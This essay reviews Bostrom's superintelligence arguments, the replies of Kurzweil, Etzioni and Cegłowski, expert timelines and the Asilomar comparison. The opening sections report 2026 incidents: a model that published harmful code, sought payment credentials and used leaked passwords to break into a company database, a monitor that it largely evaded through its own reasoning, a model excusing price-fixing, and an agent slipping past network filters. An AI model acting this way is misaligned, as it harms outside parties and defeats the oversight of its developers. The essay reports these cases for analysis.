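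The most serious case involved a model called Claude Mythos 5. It set out to publish harmful code on PyPI, a public library from which programmers install most Python software, and needed an email address to register. It tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number, then found a free email provider instead. Fifteen systems installed the package. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's database.

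To reach an unrelated end, the model pursued money, an account and other people's passwords, none of which were part of the exercise. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale. Anthropic found no sign of the more alarming aims in Bostrom's list. None of the models pursued a goal beyond the exercise, coordinated with other systems or tried to hide what it had done, and in some cases they tried to stop the task.

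Anthropic found that the models were reckless and that their reasoning was biased, because they interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, despite plenty of evidence that it was real. The researchers reran the model from various points in the record with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it mostly continued anyway and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

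This differs from a treacherous turn and in one respect is the reverse. Bostrom's deceptive machine behaves well because it believes people are testing it, whereas Mythos 5 behaved badly while describing its situation as a test. Some findings, however, weaken the evidence that Mythos 5 was honest. It admitted possible harm more readily when the researchers told it no outside observer would see the answer. Studies of its internal activity also weakly suggested that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state.

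A reckless model can still get past tests and monitors without planning to. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. One of its monitoring systems, a kind of tripwire, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. When the researchers showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, without the reasoning, it flagged about half.

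Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The newer models did so only when they had correctly concluded that the environment was fake, so the result does not show how often they would do it in the real world.

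Training can evidently improve a model's motives, but commercial considerations can get in the way. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 on exercises that reward a model for accepting failure when it meets a legitimate obstacle, but released a version trained without them, partly because employees found that version much more usable. The company now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. It also reports that another model, Claude Fable 5, made excuses for fixing prices in a business simulation after earlier calling the practice unethical. Davis's proposal would face the same problem, since a model can know that something is wrong and still do it.

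Google has confirmed that its models, like Anthropic's, entered real companies' systems during tests, The Indian Express reported in September 2026.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot service. According to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

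Bostrom's main worry about confinement was that a highly intelligent machine would persuade people to let it out. In these cases, the systems used openings that people had left. Engineers can close such openings, which makes these cases more encouraging than the one Bostrom feared, but it is also more worrying that the systems did not need to be superintelligent to use them.

Establishing whether worse motives lie undetected is much harder. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that severe unknown misalignment (a tendency to act against the developers' intentions) across all situations is very unlikely. It also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section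 in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Their review relied only on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing. If the models' limited ability is the main reason for reassurance, that reassurance will weaken as they improve.

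The laboratories continued to compete throughout. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that they had signed a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier", but that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before, although its chief executive had called for a slowdown.

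### Bostrom's later view of when to build

Bostrom writes on his website that people could have used the years since his book *Superintelligence* to prepare, but "mostly spent the time on the couch munching potato chips". He now expects superintelligence before very long, and still wants people to build it.

Bostrom never wanted work on superintelligence to be abandoned. On Reddit in 2014, he said it would be bad news if superintelligence turned out to be physically impossible. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he builds on that view to argue against long delays. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people already die every day without it.

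His simplest calculation compares the 40 years of life people have left on average with the 1,400 they could expect if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Building superintelligence now would raise life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the risk that it kills everyone. This is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on how many years the hoped-for medicine would add. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

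Bostrom then allows the risk to fall while people wait. In the basic version, the best moment to launch comes when the risk has dropped to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r the speed at which safety work reduces the risk. Starting from a 50 per cent risk, the formula gives these results:

| Fall in risk per year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
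|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

Waiting is pointless if safety research progresses very slowly, and it need not last long if the research moves very fast. Bostrom expects the fastest progress just after developers have a system capable enough to become superintelligent, because they can then study that system directly. He therefore suggests reaching that point quickly and pausing briefly before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

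A pause could also backfire. If it came too early, people might be less willing to pause when it mattered. It might also push work into secret or military projects, or let unused computing power accumulate, which could make later progress more explosive. Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive if a leading developer uses its lead to take precautions, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts the current lead at only a few months. According to Shortform's *#2525* (2026), a summary of his July interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan, he thought that a brief slowdown just before superintelligence could make the outcome much safer, but doubted that competition would allow it.

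*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only the interests of people who are already alive. In 2014, by contrast, Bostrom called reducing existential risk "our principal moral priority", at least from an impersonal perspective, which also counts everyone who might live later. He argued in 2003, and acknowledges in a footnote to the paper, that from this perspective even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. When he posted the paper on a discussion forum, he explained that he had left this analysis for future work that "might never get done".

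In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the paper an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances, though he had praised Bostrom's 2014 book as possibly the most important alarm bell ever. Bostrom, however, says that the analysis by itself implies no particular policy. A reader who cares about future generations cannot take the short delays in his tables as advice, because the calculation gives those generations no weight.

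## How Kurzweil and other technologists answered

Ray Kurzweil was the first to speak after Bostrom's lecture at Google. Three months later, he set out his own position in *Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence* (2014), an essay for TIME. He was replying to recent warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, but he also disputed many of Bostrom's arguments, though he did not mention Bostrom.

### Kurzweil's optimism

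Kurzweil does not deny that AI could become an existential threat, but he points out that it would not be the first, recalling the civil-defence drills of his childhood, when he sat under his school desk. He argues that technology has always brought both benefits and harm, as fire kept people warm but also burned down their villages. He thinks people have handled this rather well. Citing the psychologist Steven Pinker, he writes that the death rate in war has fallen several hundredfold in six centuries and that murder has also become far rarer.

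Kurzweil also rejected the idea that a few people would fight for control of "the AI". He wrote that in 2014 one or two billion people already had AI, and that a child in Africa with a smartphone had better access to knowledge than the American president had had twenty years earlier. He expected AI to enhance almost everyone's mental abilities within a decade. People would still fight one another, he thought, but all sides would have AI.

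Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2029, decades earlier than most people in the field did, and still thought there was time to devise ethical standards. His model was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on how to handle the new technique of combining DNA from different organisms. He also mentioned Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, although in the story that introduced them a robot runs in circles when two of the laws conflict. He suggested defining each AI program's mission clearly and building in encrypted safeguards against unauthorised use. Those safeguards would help against thieves and terrorists, but Bostrom was worried about the danger from a system even when its authorised owners were the ones running it.

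Ten years later, Kurzweil (2024) reached much the same conclusion in *The Promise and Peril of AI* but conceded more. He accepts that people will not fully understand most of a superintelligent AI's decisions, even if it explains them, and that military powers have strong incentives to race to build it and neglect safety. He finds some hope in the market, because he expects people to build AI to solve their own problems and to reject versions that do not. Bostrom's treacherous turn poses a problem for this argument, since customers would accept a machine that behaved well until it no longer had to.

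More fundamentally, Kurzweil is confident because he expects people to merge with AI. He writes that brain-computer interfaces will arrive in the 2030s and that human thought will be largely nonbiological by the end of that decade. He thinks AI will reflect our values because it will, in an important sense, be us.

But by Kurzweil's own dates, machines would match people several years before people could merge with them. This matters less if superintelligence takes much longer, and Kurzweil expects the singularity, a complete transformation of civilisation by technology, only in 2045, sixteen years after machines match people. The AI developer Ben Goertzel thought Bostrom exaggerated the dangers, but in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015) he agreed with Bostrom that superintelligence would follow much sooner than that. If they are right, the merger could come too late.

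Kurzweil also takes comfort in the fact that the nuclear war most people around him had expected never came. Bostrom's institute named a room after Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who, as Khatchadourian tells it, dissuaded his captain from a nuclear strike during the Cuban missile crisis. If avoiding nuclear war depended on one officer, people survived partly by luck.

### Too remote to work on

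Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, thought people were confusing intelligence with autonomy. The University of Washington's computer science department quoted his argument in *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014). He compared the idea of an AI acting for its own purposes to a calculator deciding to make its own calculations. He added that AI programs at the time could not pass a fourth-grade science test.

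Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, was just as dismissive. He told Khatchadourian that AI was "eons away" and that it was ridiculous to discuss such things so early. Etzioni was more careful, agreeing that the field would one day face profound philosophical questions. He had written briefly about them decades before, but had concluded that the problem was too remote to think about productively.

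Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell replied to Etzioni in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Dafoe and Russell, 2016). They argue that a badly chosen objective is dangerous even if the machine never develops wishes of its own. They also argue that a lack of urgency doesn't justify inaction, since nobody would ignore climate change just because its worst effects were more than 25 years away.

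Etzioni's calculator comparison fits AI less well now, partly because of companies like his own. He co-founded Vercept, which makes an AI agent that reads the user's screen, finds the buttons and carries out tasks. In an interview with GeekWire (2026), he still called such agents tools, though "power tools", and complained that they might save an hour and a half on one request and produce garbage on a nearly identical one. The agents that broke into real systems in 2026 did not need purposes of their own to do so.

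His doubt about productive work has held up better. Goertzel remarked that the mathematicians at MIRI who were proving theorems about safe AI in 2015 had not yet produced any results with implications for the practical world. Researchers who start decades early may study the wrong kind of machine. However, MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) argues that an early start wastes little if the problem is easy, while a late start could be disastrous if it is hard. This reasoning justifies a small early effort much more clearly than a large one.

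### Cegłowski's talk to web developers

MIRI was answering Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer who had attacked Bostrom's argument at a conference in Zagreb in October 2016. In *Superintelligence*, Cegłowski (2016) breaks the argument into six premises: minds exist; they arise from ordinary physics; many kinds of mind are possible; computers can still become much faster; an artificial mind would work at a computer's speed; and it would want to improve itself repeatedly. He mostly accepts the first four. His best objections are to the last two and to the step from intelligence to power, which the list leaves out.

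He illustrates that step with Stephen Hawking's cat. Hawking was vastly more intelligent than a cat, but he could not make it get into its carrier if it did not want to. Similarly, an AI on a server would have no body and would have to persuade people to do things for it. Greater numbers and better weapons do not always help either, since Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to wipe out the emus in the 1930s.

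MIRI replies that an AI with an internet connection could trade shares, rent computers and hire people, just as someone who needs a cat in a carrier can pay a stranger to do it. People are also easier to persuade than cats, because they act on abstract reasons. This reply is more convincing about how an AI could get a foothold than about how it could take over the world. Cegłowski points out that Intel's best chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to make a chip. MIRI answers that an AI could copy itself until it had whole villages of Einsteins, but those copies would still depend on other people's factories.

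Cegłowski's most technical objection is that real AI does not improve in the way Bostrom's argument requires. Its successes came from training fairly simple neural networks on huge amounts of data. The trained networks are opaque and contain no part that anyone could keep adjusting to make the whole network smarter. The only way to improve them is to retrain them on more data. He also argues that learning takes time, and that an AI that had to learn from people would have to learn at their pace.

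MIRI has a good answer about the pace. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, has seen 100,000 after 20 years. Britain's National Health Service deals with that many in about 3.6 hours, so a machine trained on one year of its records would have the equivalent of nearly 50,000 years of experience. Cegłowski's account of the mechanism fit the next decade well, since developers improved AI mainly by training larger networks on more data. But he treated retraining as an obstacle to self-improvement, and AI systems now help with retraining.

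He also doubts that a complex mind would have a simple goal. He says a paperclip maximiser might spend its time writing poems about paperclips, and that the cleverest person he ever met was a roommate who lay around playing World of Warcraft. MIRI compares the maximiser to a corporation, which may develop very complicated plans for the single purpose of making money. It concedes that the roommate is a useful example, because if clever minds can have modest ambitions, developers might be able to build machines that do too. But they would have to do so deliberately, because a machine that only played video games would not make money.

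Goertzel makes a more precise version of this objection. He writes that Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments establish that a disaster is possible, but that the two often talk as if they had shown it to be likely. He thinks the danger is specific to machines designed to maximise a reward. This is less reassuring now that developers use rewards to train their most capable models. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned in November 2026 that such training favours high scores over actual help, and that models are learning to game the grading.

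Much of Cegłowski's talk is about the people who believe in AI risk rather than the machines. He says that if visitors in strange robes argued that a UFO was coming and you couldn't refute them, you still shouldn't join them. He compares AI risk to string theory, saying both are fun to think about but can't be tested by experiment, and thinks it distracts programmers from surveillance and from the ways people use AI to exploit one another. Clever people do talk themselves into nonsense, and in 2016 this was a fair reason for caution. It is a weaker reason now that researchers have begun to test parts of Bostrom's argument on real systems. Someone could reasonably share both Cegłowski's worries about surveillance and Bostrom's about superintelligence.

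### One dominant project or many

Kurzweil's picture of AI in billions of hands concerns both who uses AI and who controls it. By late 2026 more than a billion people used AI, but only a few companies trained the leading systems and could change or withdraw them. If millions of people rely on copies of the same model, they are all exposed to its faults.

Those few companies were very close together. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon topped the rankings of the testing company Artificial Analysis on 28 October 2026. By 17 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second. Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Neon, entered third a day later. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were Chinese and some months behind.

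The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 174 on it when it came out on 9 November, against 169 for OpenAI's previous best. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so Anthropic was ahead by roughly four months of normal progress. Eight days later Epoch reported that OpenAI had practically caught up.

This favours Kurzweil so far, although companies have stronger models they have not released, and rankings cannot show how far apart those are. Bostrom could reply that a lead of a few weeks is enough if the takeoff is shorter still. The gaps between companies as AI does more of the research should show who is right. A single dominant project will look less and less likely if rivals keep catching up within weeks, but Bostrom was right to worry if one company's lead grows month after month.

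Several competing projects would not necessarily be safer than one. They have more reason to hurry, as Kurzweil accepted in 2024, and they may all make the same mistakes, as the break-ins by Anthropic's and Google's models suggest.

### How far away

For the book, Bostrom relied partly on a survey that he and the philosopher Vincent Müller conducted in 2012 and 2013. They asked when machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The blog Slate Star Codex complained that the survey oversampled "weird futurist conferences", and a large share of the answers did come from people at meetings on general AI. But Müller and Bostrom also reported answers from the most-cited researchers separately, and those researchers gave a date only ten years later than the respondents overall.

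In March 2016, Etzioni ran his own survey, asking 193 fellows of the main American AI association when "we" would achieve superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. The results, from AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, appear here with those of Müller and Bostrom and of a larger survey by Katja Grace and colleagues.

| Survey | Answers | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, everyone | 170 | Machines that can do most professions | Even odds by 2040 |
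| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited researchers | 29 | The same | Even odds by 2050 |
| Etzioni, 2016 | 80 | Superintelligence | Within 10 years 0%; in 10–25 years 7.5%; later 67.5%; never 25% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | Even odds by about 2061 |

Etzioni thought his results refuted Bostrom, because he considered anything more than 25 years away to be beyond the foreseeable horizon. Dafoe and Russell replied that the two surveys' results were consistent, and that three quarters of Etzioni's respondents thought superintelligence would come. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years". Unlike Etzioni, Müller and Bostrom had asked about the danger, and more than half of the most-cited researchers who replied saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity.

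None of Etzioni's respondents expected superintelligence within ten years, and nobody had built it when that period ended in March 2026. Other forecasts of slow progress failed quickly. In October 2014, a month after the Google lecture, the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio predicted that machines would need at least twenty years to learn to describe what is in a picture. One month later, Khatchadourian reports, Google announced a system that wrote captions for photographs. Poggio said that the system did not understand what it saw. In 2019, a program from Etzioni's institute scored over 90 per cent on the multiple-choice part of an eighth-grade science exam.

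Geoffrey Hinton publicly changed his mind about when superintelligence would arrive, but he was pessimistic about controlling it all along. At the Royal Society in 2015, he told Bostrom that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070". He thought political systems would use it to terrorise people, and told Khatchadourian that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. He continued his research because the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". When he left Google in 2023, he said he no longer believed that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away. In November 2026, at the lectures in Toronto that bear his name, he said that superintelligence is closer than expected and that we do not know how to keep it under control, according to Field.

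Christiano, who gave the lectures, saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would be in charge and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the American military, according to Wells (2026) in *Driverless*. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had gone further in July, saying on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Altman has a commercial interest in such claims, and Hinton's first estimate shows that a leading expert can be very wrong about dates. But the shift in expert opinion since 2015 is hard to reconcile with Etzioni's view that the problem was too remote to work on.

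In a 2020 article, reprinted with a critic's comments in *Response to Oren Etzioni*, Etzioni said what would change his mind. He proposed watching for early warnings, like canaries in a coal mine, including fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and limited versions of the Turing test, such as working out what a pronoun refers to in a tricky sentence. By 2026 language models could largely do the pronoun task, and driverless taxis carried passengers in several American cities, though only within set areas, so some of his warning signs had appeared or were starting to appear. Kurzweil's date for human-level AI and the end of Christiano's three years both fall in 2029, but an uneventful 2029 would count more against Kurzweil, because Christiano spoke of a risk and not a certainty.

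### Does the Asilomar comparison hold?

Kurzweil's best evidence that people can control a dangerous technology is the history of genetic engineering. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and agreed to resume most of them under precautions that matched the estimated risk. American funding rules followed in 1976. Kurzweil writes that in the 39 years since the conference there had been "no significant problems, accidental or intentional".

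That claim is too strong. In 1999 an 18-year-old volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died after doctors injected him with an engineered virus in a gene-therapy trial. Soviet scientists secretly used genetic engineering to develop antibiotic-resistant bacteria for weapons. Two months before Kurzweil's essay, the American government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza and two other viruses more dangerous. Still, the epidemic that people feared in 1975, caused by engineered bacteria escaping a laboratory, had not happened.

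It is hard to know how much the rules helped. The experiments turned out to be less dangerous than scientists had feared, and the authorities relaxed the rules within a few years. If the danger was small, much laxer rules might have produced the same good record. The biologists' work was also easier to control than AI development. Most biologists depended on public grants, which the government could withhold, whereas AI companies have their own money and compete for enormous profits. Bacteria also don't plan an escape or behave differently when watched, as an advanced AI might.

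Kurzweil attended a 2017 conference of AI researchers at Asilomar, where they agreed on a list of principles. He writes that technology companies' voluntary commitments in 2023 closely reflected two of these, on explaining failures and on automated decisions in court. Another principle is almost identical to Bostrom's recommendation that superintelligence should benefit all humanity, so the two men agree about the aim. Kurzweil expects early regulation to contain mistakes, and thinks the main question is how quickly policymakers can learn from them. This is sensible if policymakers get several attempts, but a fast takeoff would not allow that.

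Some people who doubt that ordinary regulation will be enough want much more time. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That would be a wait of about 14 years, compared with about seven months for the biologists who held off in 1974 until the conference.

The biologists could also measure whether their precautions worked. For some of the riskier experiments, the 1976 rules called for a weakened strain of bacteria, and its makers had to show that no more than one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. AI developers cannot yet offer comparable evidence, as METR's review of Anthropic's report showed. Kurzweil's comparison would be much more convincing if developers could pass such a test, and if a regulator could keep a profitable system switched off until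 they did.
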